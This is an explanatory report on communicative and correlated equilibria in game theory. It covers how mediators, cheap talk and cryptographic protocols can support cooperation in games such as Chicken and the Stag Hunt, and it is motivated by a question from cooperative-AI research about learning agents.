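# Communicative equilibria: can communication support cooperation among learning agents?

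## The question and the games used to study it

In game theory, an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no participant can do better by changing only their own behaviour. In a communicative equilibrium, the participants talk to each other before they act, or they receive advice from outside the game, and what they do depends on these messages. For example, drivers at a crossing without a traffic light have to guess what the others will do. A light cannot force anyone to stop, but a driver who sees red does better by stopping, because the drivers on the other road see green and will go.

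Communicative equilibria can let people, firms or computer programs do better together than they would without communicating. It is less clear whether they will, particularly for agents that learn by trial and error, which may never discover how the messages are useful.

The question in this form comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a survey, written mostly by DeepMind researchers, that urged the field to study how agents can improve their joint welfare. In a short paragraph at the end of a subsection on teaching, Dafoe and colleagues note that teaching affects which equilibrium a group reaches, and they mention two results. In evolutionary models, correlated equilibria, in which players follow recommendations from a common source, can solve problems where interests partly conflict. And agents that learn separately by a "no-regret" rule, one whose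 average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks to zero, provably converge to a weaker kind of equilibrium called coarse correlated equilibrium. Dafoe and colleagues then call for research into "the nature of communicative equilibria and how they might support cooperation".

Dafoe and colleagues do not define "communicative equilibrium", and the results just before it do not make its meaning clear. The learners in the no-regret theorem, for instance, never exchange messages. Since no agreed definition exists, this report uses the term loosely for any stable pattern of play that depends on messages or recommendations.

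The near-identical term "communication equilibrium" has a precise meaning, which Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed in the 1980s. A trusted mediator, who cannot force anyone to act, collects private reports from the players and sends each a private recommendation. In equilibrium, no player gains by misreporting or disobeying. Forges's *Correlated Equilibria and Communication in Games* credits Robert Aumann with correlated equilibrium, the special case in which the mediator collects no reports. The looser term "communicative equilibrium" covers both concepts, as well as two hunters who settle their plans over breakfast without a mediator and signalling habits that a population of simple learners develops.

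### Three games

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how much each player values each combination of actions. The relevant games here are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Players with wholly opposed interests have nothing to gain from cooperating, and players with identical interests have no reason to lie. Situations where players can gain from cooperating are common. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of the 144 distinct games with two players and two actions each, classified by how the players rank the outcomes. The overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest.

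The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff given what the others do. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting is therefore always the best response, and cooperating is strictly dominated, meaning that one other action always yields more, whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection, even though both players would be better off if both cooperated.

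The Stag Hunt has a different difficulty. Hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, but any one of them can run off after a hare alone. *Evolutionary games on graphs* traces the story to Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). In the version used here, each player gets 9 if both choose stag, the risky action, and 7 if both choose hare, the safe one. If they differ, the player who chose hare gets 8 and the other gets 0. The numbers come from a 1990 example of Aumann's, which Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested on students in Barcelona with the payoffs multiplied by ten.

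Taking the risk is now the best response to a partner who takes it, and playing safe is the best response to a partner who plays safe, so both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. Economists call the first payoff-dominant, because it gives both players more, and the second risk-dominant, because playing safe is the better choice for a player with no idea what the other will do. If a player thinks the partner will take the risk with probability p, taking the risk yields 9p points on average, while playing safe yields 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. Taking the risk is therefore better only if p is above 7/8, even though each player gets only two more points when both take it than when both play safe.

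In many versions of the game, the safe action pays the same whatever the partner does, as hunting hare would in Rousseau's story. Here it pays 8 if the partner takes the risk and 7 if not, so even a player who means to play safe would like the partner to hunt the stag, which matters once the players start making promises.

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both are pacific and swerve, each gets 8. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 10 and the pacific one gets 3. If both are aggressive, each gets 0. The best response to an aggressive player is to swerve, since 3 beats 0, and the best response to a pacific player is to be aggressive, since 10 beats 8. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which one player is aggressive and the other swerves, and each player prefers the one in which the other swerves.

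Chicken also has an equilibrium in which the players randomise. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023), which uses the same payoffs, shows that each player is then pacific with probability 3/5 and earns 6 on average. This equilibrium treats the players equally but is wasteful, because 16 per cent of the time (2/5 × 2/5) both are aggressive and get nothing. The Stag Hunt also has a randomised equilibrium, with the probability of 7/8 computed above.

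| Game | Cooperative action | Both cooperate | Neither does | Only one does (cooperator, other) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | Neither cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | Risky | 9, 9 | 7, 7 | 0, 8 | Both cooperate, or neither does |
| Chicken | Pacific | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | 3, 10 | Exactly one cooperates |

Calling all three actions in the second column "cooperative" needs some justification. Duffy and Feltovich (2000) faced the same naming problem in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, when they ran these three games with different payoffs. They noted that in each game, one of the two actions raises the other player's payoff, or at least never lowers it, whatever the other player does. With the payoffs above, that action always raises it. For example, a pacific driver raises the other driver's payoff from 3 to 8 if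 the other is also pacific, and from 0 to 10 if the other is aggressive.

Dafoe and colleagues define a cooperative outcome, as distinct from a cooperative action, using the economists' idea of Pareto superiority: it leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off than some other possible outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation meets this definition because both players do better than under mutual non-cooperation. In Chicken, mutual pacifism gives the largest total, 16 against 13, but it is not Pareto-superior to an outcome where one player gives way, because the aggressive player would drop from 10 to 8. Every outcome other than the collision is Pareto-superior to it. Cooperation in Chicken therefore means both players being pacific, and avoiding the crash counts as a lesser success.

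### Messages, secrets and learning

Dafoe and colleagues also discuss these three games, again with different payoffs, and find communication less helpful in each successive game. In the Stag Hunt, a player who says "stag" and is understood can bring both players to the better outcome. In Chicken, one player may say they will drive straight while the other pretends not to hear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they write, no amount of communication would help.

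The communication studied is mostly cheap talk, meaning messages that do not directly affect payoffs, are not binding and cannot be verified. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) describes the usual way to add cheap talk to a game. The players exchange messages, then each plays an action in the original game, and the payoffs depend only on the actions. The paper also assumes that recipients know who sent each message and that nobody alters it on the way, which real channels do not guarantee.

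Adding cheap talk to a game never removes an existing equilibrium. The players can always send noise and ignore what they hear, and so play as they would without communication. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026) concludes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that if agents end a training run ignoring their communication channel, training has not necessarily failed. The agents may have found one of the game's equilibria, and a larger channel would not fix that.

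In the three games everyone knows all the payoffs, so the players can only talk about their intentions. In many situations there is also private information, which one player knows and another does not. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a firm that must decide whether to fight a newcomer to its market without knowing whether the newcomer is strong or weak. With the payoffs in that example, and if both types of newcomer enter, the firm should fight when it thinks the chance of a strong one is below a third. Asking the newcomer wouldn't help, because a weak one also wants to avoid a fight and would also say it was strong. In a communication equilibrium, the mediator collects reports about private facts like this, so the definition requires that honesty be worthwhile for the players.

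A learning agent changes its behaviour based on experience. The simplest learning agents repeat actions that have brought high rewards and drop those that have not, without modelling the game or the other players. Many agents in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, work this way. Natural selection does something similar to a whole population, since strategies that bring higher rewards leave more copies. More elaborate agents build a model of the other players and use it to plan.

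An agent can treat other agents as part of its environment, and Garrido-Merchán notes that this is correct as long as their behavior stays fixed. Learning is harder when all the agents are learning at once, because what an agent has learned about its partner may no longer be true once the partner changes.

### Splitting the question

The question of whether communication can support cooperation among learning agents combines three questions, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

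Whether a cooperative equilibrium with messages exists can be settled by proof, and the three games differ. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cheap talk leaves cooperation strictly dominated, so no equilibrium includes it. In the Stag Hunt, the cooperative outcome is an equilibrium even without messages, so messages only have to help the players choose it. In Chicken, messages might create new equilibria. Without messages, no Nash equilibrium gives both players more than 6, yet they would get 8 each if both were pacific. This raises the question of how much of that gap a well-designed signal could close.

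Whether such an equilibrium exists is a separate question from whether learners reach it. Garrido-Merchán assigns the first to game theorists, who ask whether informative talk is self-enforcing, and the second to reinforcement-learning researchers, who ask whether agents will learn to use the channel during training. The answers are connected because, according to Garrido-Merchán, a protocol that is not an equilibrium will not survive training, however the agents are designed. That seems right for learners that pursue their own payoff and keep learning for long enough, but not all learners do both.

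The existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not guarantee that learning agents will reach it. Dafoe and colleagues say that reaching one is often harder than staying there, because agents that have never cooperated have not experienced the benefits. Under the Stag Hunt payoffs, an agent whose partners play safe more than one time in eight earns more by playing safe itself. If it learns from its earnings, it will learn to play safe, which gives its partners even less reason to risk cooperating.

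A Nash equilibrium protects cooperation only against a single player who changes strategy while the others keep theirs. It doesn't protect against several players who change together, or against an agent that tries to shape what the others learn. Learners may also cooperate without being at an equilibrium, and then even a single player can gain by exploiting the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if agents have come to trust a friendly message, anyone who sends it and then defects gets 5 points. In Chicken, a player who announces aggression and ignores the reply gets 10 against everyone who gives way, at least until it meets another player who does the same. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, a player who promises to take the risk, is believed, and then plays safe gets 8, one point less than for keeping the promise.

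## What a trusted mediator can achieve: correlated and communication equilibrium

Two drivers playing Chicken can improve on their 6 points each by flipping a coin that both can see. On heads, the first driver is aggressive and the second swerves, and on tails they swap. Either way, each driver is playing a best response to the other, so neither has a reason to break the agreement. They never crash, and each averages 6.5 points, halfway between the 10 for being aggressive and the 3 for swerving.

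A mediator can do better than the coin by telling each driver less. Suppose the mediator has three cards. On one, both drivers are pacific. On each of the other two, one driver is aggressive and the other is pacific. The mediator draws a card at random and privately tells each driver only that driver's own move.

A driver who hears "aggressive" knows that the other heard "pacific", and does better by obeying (10) than by swerving (8). A driver who hears "pacific" can't tell which of two cards the mediator drew, so the other driver is equally likely to be pacific or aggressive. Obeying yields an average of (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5, and disobeying yields (10 + 0)/2 = 5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each averages (8 + 10 + 3)/3 = 7.

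This is a correlated equilibrium. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974 with a similar device in a game with three actions per player, an example that Forges and Ray (2024) revisit in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. The game's best Nash equilibrium for both players gives them about 4.67 each. They get 5 each with Aumann's device, which picks A, B or C with equal probability, then tells one player only whether it picked A and the other only whether it picked C. Aumann was mainly interested in players who base their choices on outside events, such as horse races and elections, and who may disagree about the odds.

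### The definition

A correlated equilibrium is a lottery over combinations of actions. The mediator draws a combination with known probabilities and privately tells each player their own part of it. The lottery is an equilibrium if every player does best by obeying every recommendation they might receive, as long as the others obey theirs. Write p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for the probability that the mediator recommends aᵢ to player i and a₋ᵢ to everyone else, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. Then for every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

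Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over everything the mediator might have recommended to the others. The left side is the value of obeying aᵢ and the right side is the value of playing bᵢ instead, both multiplied by the chance of hearing aᵢ in the first place.

Real signals rarely name actions. Drivers respond to a coloured light, and firms might respond to a news item that each of them reads differently. The definition still covers these cases, because a mediator can replace each signal with the action the player would have taken on seeing it. The player then knows no more than before, so if no deviation was profitable with the original signal, none is profitable now.

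Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which a player's recommendation gives no information about the other players' recommendations. Every game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium, so it also has a correlated equilibrium. Because the inequalities are linear in the probabilities, any weighted average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. This does not hold for Nash equilibria. For example, the coin toss in Chicken is an average of two Nash equilibria, but players who randomise independently cannot reproduce it.

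### How much of the gap a signal can close

With the three cards, each driver gets one point less than the 8 they would get if both were always pacific. To find the best possible lottery, let x be the probability that both are pacific, y₁ the probability that only driver 1 is pacific, y₂ the probability that only driver 2 is, and z the probability of a crash.

When driver 1 hears "pacific", obeying is worth 8x + 3y₁ and disobeying is worth 10x, so driver 1 obeys only if 3y₁ ≥ 2x. Likewise, driver 2 obeys only if 3y₂ ≥ 2x. To raise x, the chance of the outcome with the largest total payoff, the mediator must therefore also raise the chance that a pacific driver meets an aggressive one. A crash gives both drivers zero, so the best lottery sets z to zero. The total payoff is then 16x + 13(y₁ + y₂), which is largest when x is as high as the constraints allow, at y₁ = y₂ = 2x/3. Since the probabilities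 add up to 1, x = 3/7 and y₁ = y₂ = 2/7. Each driver averages (3 × 8 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 10)/7 = 50/7, or about 7.14.

| Arrangement | Both pacific | Exactly one pacific | Crash | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each randomises alone | 9/25 | 12/25 | 4/25 | 6 |
| Public coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Three cards | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 7 |
| Best lottery | 3/7 | 4/7 | 0 | 7.14 |
| Always pacific (not an equilibrium) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

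Mediation therefore closes four sevenths of the gap between 6 and 8. No signal can close the rest, because a driver who is too sure that the other will swerve will not swerve.

The best lottery also has no safety margin. A driver who hears "pacific" believes that the other is pacific with probability 3/5, and at that probability obeying and disobeying both give an expected payoff of 6. With the three cards, the probability is 1/2, and obeying is better by half a point. A designer who worries that the players will make mistakes or slightly misjudge the odds may prefer the three cards, even though their expected payoff is 0.14 lower.

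The value of a private signal depends on the payoffs. Forges and Ray give a general formula for the best symmetric lottery in Chicken, which yields the same 2/7 here. They also discuss a version in which each driver gets 2 in a crash and 14 if both are pacific; otherwise, the aggressive driver gets 17 and the pacific one 11. In that version, a private signal adds nothing, because tossing a coin to decide who is aggressive already gives each driver an average of 14.

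### Why the recommendations must be private

Suppose the mediator draws from the same three cards but reads the whole card aloud. When the card tells both drivers to swerve, each knows that the other intends to, so either can raise their own payoff from 8 to 10 by not swerving.

If the mediator makes its announcements publicly, each player knows what the others are about to do, so every announcement has to be a Nash equilibrium by itself. A public mediator can therefore only average over Nash equilibria, and in Chicken the best average that treats the drivers equally is the 6.5 from the coin. Any gain above that comes from keeping each driver unsure of what the other heard. Without a mediator, two players who simply talk have difficulty creating this uncertainty, because each hears everything the other says.

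In many games even private recommendations achieve nothing new. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is strictly dominated, so a player told to cooperate always gains by disobeying, and no correlated equilibrium includes that recommendation. In the Stag Hunt, the mediator can only steer the players towards an existing equilibrium. Forges and Ray list further cases, including games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. They also cite Liu's 1996 proof that when firms choose how much to produce, with constant unit costs and demand that falls linearly with price, the only correlated equilibrium is the ordinary competitive one. A mediator who only makes recommendations therefore cannot help such firms restrict output in a single round.

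### When players know different things

A mediator who only sends recommendations can't use what the players know. Suppose one of two projects is good, each with probability 1/2, and only player 1 knows which. Both players choose a project at the same time. If player 1 picks the good one, both get 1 if player 2 picked it too, and both lose 1 if not. If player 1 picks the bad one, both get 0. If player 1 can't report to the mediator, player 2's choice cannot depend on which project is good, so it is right half the time. Player 1 then does best by picking the good project when player 2 does and the bad one otherwise, which gives each player an average of 1/2. If player 1 can first tell the mediator which project is good, the mediator can recommend it to both players, and each gets 1 every time.

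Communication equilibrium adds these reports. Myerson and Forges developed it in papers published between 1982 and 1986. Game theorists summarise a player's private information as a "type", such as a firm's costs or whether a newcomer to a market is strong. Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, set out the order of play:

1. Each player learns their own type.
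2. Each player privately reports a type to the mediator, truthfully or not.
3. The mediator draws a combination of actions, with probabilities that depend on the reports.
4. The mediator privately recommends to each player their part of it.
5. The players choose their actions, obeying or not, and receive their payoffs.

Vida and Forges call a player sincere if they report their true type and obedient if they follow the recommendation. The mediator's plan is a communication equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from sincerity, from obedience, or from both at once, while everyone else is sincere and obedient. Write q(a | t) for the probability that the mediator recommends the combination a after the reports t, and p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) for player i's beliefs about the other types. Then

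Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · q(a | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(t, a) ≥ Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · q(a | sᵢ, t₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(t, rᵢ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)

for every true type tᵢ, every report sᵢ and every rule rᵢ for turning recommendations into actions. The sums run over the other players' types and all combinations of actions.

Testing honesty and obedience together is stricter than testing each separately. A worker might gain nothing by exaggerating their skill if they then do the hard job they are assigned, and nothing by reporting their skill honestly and then shirking the easy job. They might still gain by exaggerating their skill and then shirking the hard job.

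The test also shows when a mediator is useless. In the market-entry example, both types of newcomer would send whichever report made a fight less likely. The mediator therefore has to recommend a fight equally often after either report, so the established firm learns nothing about the newcomer's type.

Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, extended the definition to games with several rounds, in which the mediator can collect reports and give advice during play. The timing of the advice can matter even when nobody has private information at the start. Forges and Ray take an example from Myerson in which player 1 can stop the game at once, giving both players 3, or continue to a second stage. In that stage, if the players match, one gets 7 and the other 2, and if they don't, both get nothing. If the mediator gives all the advice before the game starts, player 1 will never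 continue towards the outcome that pays player 1 only 2, since stopping pays 3. Player 2 therefore never gets more than 3. If instead the mediator waits until player 1 has continued before tossing a coin to choose between the two matches, each player expects 4.5, so player 1 is willing to continue.

### The revelation principle

Players can communicate in countless ways, such as talking for hours, voting, or sending letters through go-betweens. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to examine each one, because any outcome that players can reach in equilibrium with some system of communication is also the outcome of a communication equilibrium with a single round of reports and recommendations. Myerson proved a general version in 1982 for a principal, such as a company owner, who coordinates agents with private information and private actions. In *Interacting mechanisms*, Forges, Koessler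 and Salamanca (2024) point out that the proof covers every equilibrium outcome, and so also applies to a mediator with no interests of their own.

The proof constructs a mediator that imitates the players' communication. Given any system of communication and any equilibrium of it, the mediator asks each player for their type, simulates the whole exchange as those types would have conducted it, and tells each player the action they would have ended up taking. If a player could gain by lying to the mediator, they could have gained in the original exchange by talking as another type would. If they could gain by disobeying, they could have gained originally by taking a different action at the end. Neither was possible, because the original behaviour was an equilibrium.

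This is why non-binding communication, however rich the language, can sustain only communication equilibria among players who pursue their own payoffs. To achieve other results, the players need something more than talk, such as payments, enforceable promises or evidence. For instance, a player who can only prove their type or stay silent has fewer ways to deceive the mediator, so more plans become equilibria.

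The limit is sometimes too loose. Gerardi and Myerson (2005), in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*, give an example in which both players report their types but only one of them acts. The mediator's plan deters the other player from lying by threatening to recommend an action that would give the acting player −1, when another action would give 1. The acting player would know this and disobey. The plan still counts as a communication equilibrium, because in equilibrium nobody tells the lie and the mediator never makes that recommendation. Gerardi and Myerson show that this problem cannot arise if every combination of types has some chance of occurring, because every communication equilibrium then survives the requirement that players act sensibly even after unexpected messages.

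### A message that helps because it sometimes gets lost

A mediator can sometimes achieve more by passing on information less accurately, as a small example of Myerson's shows. A sender knows whether its type is a or b, which are equally likely. A receiver, who doesn't know the type, chooses x, y or z. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) gives the payoffs.

| Payoffs (sender, receiver) | x | y | z |
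|---|---|---|---|
| Type a | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Type b | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

With no information, the receiver expects 1.5 from x, 2 from y and 1.5 from z, so it chooses y. The sender then gets 0 as type a and 2 as type b, an average of 1.

Now let the sender send one message that always arrives. If the two types sent different messages, the receiver would choose x for type a and z for type b. Type b would then get 0, but could get 1 by sending type a's message. Sending messages at random doesn't help. Type a always wants the response closest to x, so if two messages led to different responses, only type b would send the one whose response was further from x. The receiver would know that its sender was type b and respond with z, so type b would stop sending it. All messages must therefore lead to the same response, and the receiver chooses y as before.

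Suppose instead that the sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. Type a sends it and type b does not. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows that the sender is type a and chooses x. If no pigeon arrives, either type a's pigeon got lost (probability 1/4) or the sender is type b (probability 1/2), so the probability of type a is 1/3. At that belief, the receiver's expected payoff is 2 from y or z and 1 from x, so y is a best response.

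The sender has no reason to deviate. Type a gets 1 on average by sending the pigeon and 0 by keeping it. Type b gets 2 by keeping it and 1.5 by sending it. Averaged over the types, the sender's payoff rises from 1 to 1.5 and the receiver's from 2 to 2.25.

The unreliable pigeon works because silence doesn't reveal the sender's type. If every pigeon arrived, silence would reveal type b, the receiver would choose z, and type b would start sending pigeons too. One half is the highest reliability at which this plan works, because if more pigeons got through, the chance of type a after silence would fall below 1/3 and the receiver would switch to z.

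A mediator can produce the same effect by recommending x half the time after the report "a", and y otherwise. Such noise can also help in other settings. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) studied a standard model in which an expert who knows some quantity advises a decision-maker but prefers a somewhat higher decision than the decision-maker does. They sometimes replaced the expert's message with a random one. When all quantities are equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal decision, a small amount of noise raises welfare for almost every size of the expert's bias. At the right level of noise, the players do as well as they could with any mediator.

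### Computing the best plan

The conditions for a correlated or communication equilibrium are linear in the probabilities, so finding the mediator's best plan for a given game is a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Computers routinely solve very large ones.

Suppose the mediator in the pigeon game recommends x with probability α after the report "a", z with probability β after the report "b", and y otherwise. Recommending z after "a" or x after "b" cannot improve on the best plan for either player. Type b is willing to be honest if α ≥ 2β. The receiver is willing to obey "y" if 1 + β ≥ 2α. The receiver's average payoff is 2 + (α + β)/2, and the sender's is 1 + α − β.

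Adding the two constraints gives α + β ≤ 1, so the receiver can get at most 2.5. This happens at α = 2/3 and β = 1/3, where the sender gets about 1.33. The sender's best plan is α = 1/2 and β = 0, which the pigeon implements. It gives the sender 1.5, the most any system of communication can achieve for the sender in this game. The two players would therefore want different mediators.

Nash equilibria are much harder to optimise over, because the condition that players randomise independently is not linear. Gilboa and Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium that gives every player a payoff above a given amount. This means that the worst-case running time of every known method grows very quickly with the size of the game. They also showed that the same question can be answered in polynomial time for correlated equilibria, which grows much more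 slowly. Some learning rules bring players' average behaviour to a correlated equilibrium without anyone solving a linear program.

In games with many moves, correlated equilibrium loses this advantage. Such a game can be described as a tree that branches at each move. A full strategy has to cover every situation a player might face, so the number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Finding the best correlated equilibrium is then NP-hard under all the usual extensions of the concept to such games. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) proves that the best communication equilibrium, by contrast, can be found in polynomial time.

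This is surprising at first, because communication equilibrium is the more elaborate concept. Zhang and Sandholm trace the difference to the mediator's memory. In a communication equilibrium, the mediator remembers every player's reports and can use them all when advising the next player. They show that the mediator in the usual correlated equilibria of such games is like one who remembers only the exchange with the player now being advised. This forgetting makes it hard to plan the mediator's advice well.

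Their algorithm treats the mediator as an extra player in an enlarged game. The other players' honest and obedient strategies are fixed in advance, and the program looks for the mediator's best strategy under which no player gains by deviating. The enlarged game stays manageable because the program needs to consider only one deviating player at a time, and because players never send reports that the mediator could immediately recognise as false. Its size grows roughly with the square of the original game's, or almost in proportion to it if players can withhold information but cannot lie. Zhang and Sandholm conclude that many applications used to motivate correlated equilibrium, such as a ride-sharing company directing its drivers, should use communication equilibrium or its variant with provable reports. Such a company can remember what its drivers have told it, so it has no reason to ignore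 those reports when planning.

### What the concept takes for granted

The calculations above assume that the players agree on the odds, both of the mediator's lottery and of each other's types. Economists call this a common prior. In 1987 Aumann used it to defend correlated equilibrium without a mediator. If players share a prior, each maximises their expected payoff given what they know, and all of them know this about each other, then their behaviour forms a correlated equilibrium. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial. Forges and Ray note that without it, Aumann's approach leads to a weaker concept called rationalisability, which allows any action that a player could justify by some belief about rational opponents. In Chicken this allows every outcome, including the crash, because each driver may be confident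 that the other will swerve.

Smaller disagreements matter too. Under the best lottery for Chicken, a driver who hears "pacific" will disobey if they think the probability that the other driver heard the same is even slightly above 3/5.

The players must also trust the mediator to run the announced lottery and keep each recommendation secret. A mediator who does both can still be unfair, for example by recommending in every round that driver 1 be aggressive and driver 2 swerve. Driver 2 will obey, because a payoff of 3 is better than 0. When players have private information, they must trust the mediator even more, because, as Vida and Forges point out, the mediator learns everything they know. Firms might reasonably hesitate to reveal their costs to a third party, which is one reason economists have looked for ways to replace the mediator with conversation.

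There is also only one mediator in this setup. Myerson (1982) studied several principals, each coordinating their own agents, where each principal's plan affects the others. He gave an example with two principals in which no pair of plans is stable, because at least one principal always wants to change their plan. Forges and colleagues found a second example, in which the agents have no private information.

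Finally, the definition covers only deviations by one player at a time. Suppose three players divide 300 points by majority vote, and a mediator recommends that all of them vote for 100 each. No single player can change the result, so obeying is an equilibrium. But any two could agree to vote themselves 150 each, leaving the third with nothing. Game theorists have proposed stricter versions of correlated equilibrium that withstand such pacts, but many of these cannot be reduced to a mediator recommending an action to each player.

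## What conversation can achieve without a mediator

Players without a trusted mediator can still talk to each other. The cheap-talk extension of a game adds one or more rounds of messages before the players act. If the players have types, each learns their own before talking.

Babbling is always an equilibrium of the extended game, because nobody gains by heeding random messages or by changing messages that nobody heeds.

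The revelation principle means that talk can never achieve more than a mediator could. How much talk achieves within that limit depends on how many players there are, what they know and how far their interests diverge.

### Tossing a coin by conversation

The drivers in Chicken get 6.5 points each if a public coin decides who swerves. If they have no coin that both trust, they can make the random choice by talking, using a method called a jointly controlled lottery. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) traces this method to work by Aumann and Maschler in the 1960s. Each driver tosses a coin in private, and both announce their results simultaneously. Only driver 1 swerves if the results match, and only driver 2 does if they differ.

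Driver 1 wants the announcements to differ and may lie about the toss, or not toss at all. This doesn't help, because driver 2 announces heads half the time whatever driver 1 says, so the chance of a match stays at one half. The same goes for driver 2. Their two announcements pick one of the game's Nash equilibria, so neither driver gains by deviating from it.

The announcements have to be simultaneous, since a driver who spoke second could choose the outcome. If messages arrive one after the other, the players need something like sealed envelopes, which they exchange before either opens one.

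The players can also produce uneven odds. In Wolitzky's version, each player names a number from 0 to 99, and they keep the last two digits of the sum. If either player chooses at random, all hundred results are equally likely. The players could agree that results below 37 lead to one equilibrium and the rest to another. With a large enough range of numbers, they can mix Nash equilibria in any proportions that are ratios of whole numbers.

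### Why two players can go no further

In a conversation between two people, each hears everything the other says. If driver 1 secretly tosses a coin and hints at the result, driver 1 knows exactly what driver 2 heard. After they talk, whatever one driver still keeps secret is unrelated to what the other keeps secret, so their actions are independent given what they have said. Each action must also be a best response. The drivers therefore play a Nash equilibrium after every possible conversation, and a mixture of Nash equilibria across all conversations.

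In Chicken, the three Nash equilibria give the drivers totals of 13, 13 and 12 points. No mixture of these equilibria gives a total above 13, so two drivers who only talk can average 6.5 points each, but not the 7 each they would get with the mediator's three cards.

### Three or more players

With three players, two can share a secret by talking privately. Imre Bárány proved in 1992 that with four or more players, conversation can reproduce every correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are rational.

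In a simplified case, two bystanders watch the drivers, and each has a favourite driver. The bystanders use a joint lottery to draw one of the three cards, so neither controls the draw. Then each bystander privately tells each driver that driver's move. If a driver hears two different moves, one of the bystanders has lied. The driver can then demand the record of what everyone said, and the players can see from it who lied, including the driver if the complaint was false. The other players punish whoever cheated by holding that person to the lowest payoff they can enforce. In Bárány's general version, all four people have actions to choose, so the method must also keep the senders from understanding the moves they pass on.

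This punishment may hurt the players who carry it out, and then a cheat has little reason to fear it. Elchanan Ben-Porath dealt with this by punishing a cheat with a Nash equilibrium that the cheat likes less than the agreed plan. His method works with as few as three players, though exactly three players still need a record that everyone can check. Gerardi showed that with five or more players, talk achieves exactly the correlated equilibria, even if players must act sensibly after unexpected messages. With that many players, a majority of senders can outvote a single liar, so the players need neither records nor punishments. In *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (2024), Laclau, Vida and Azacis obtained a similar result for essentially every correlated equilibrium with four players.

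In *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information*, Heller, Solan and Tomala (2012) proved that talk alone can also achieve every communication-equilibrium payoff in games played over many rounds, if there are at least three players and all have the same information at every point. But, like the mediator's plans, these schemes only have to withstand one player cheating at a time. For example, two bystanders who favoured the same driver could agree on a false card, and neither driver would notice.

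### Cryptography

Two players can get past the limit if neither has the computing power to break the other's codes. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), proved that such players can obtain the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium by exchanging messages. They use a kind of encryption that lets anyone add to an encrypted number without being able to read it. If both drivers follow the rules, they can draw one of the three cards like this:

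1. Driver 1 shuffles the cards, encrypts the two moves on each with a key that only driver 1 holds, and sends them all to driver 2.
2. Driver 2 picks a card at random, adds a secret random number to driver 2's own move, and re-encrypts both moves so that driver 1 cannot recognise the card.
3. Driver 1 decrypts the card, reads driver 1's move, and sees only a meaningless number in place of the other.
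4. Driver 1 sends that number back, and driver 2 subtracts the secret number to read driver 2's move.

Each driver now knows one move and nothing else about the card, as if a mediator had drawn it. Dodis and colleagues add zero-knowledge proofs to catch drivers who break the rules. These proofs let a driver show that a step was correct without revealing anything more.

Cryptography cannot force a driver to finish the procedure or obey the result. Driver 1 reads a move first and might quit if it is disappointing. In the scheme of Dodis and colleagues, the other player then punishes the quitter as harshly as the game allows, but again the threat may not be believable. In *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen found that empty threats can be avoided exactly when no recommendation leaves a player with a lower expected payoff than that player's worst Nash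 equilibrium would.

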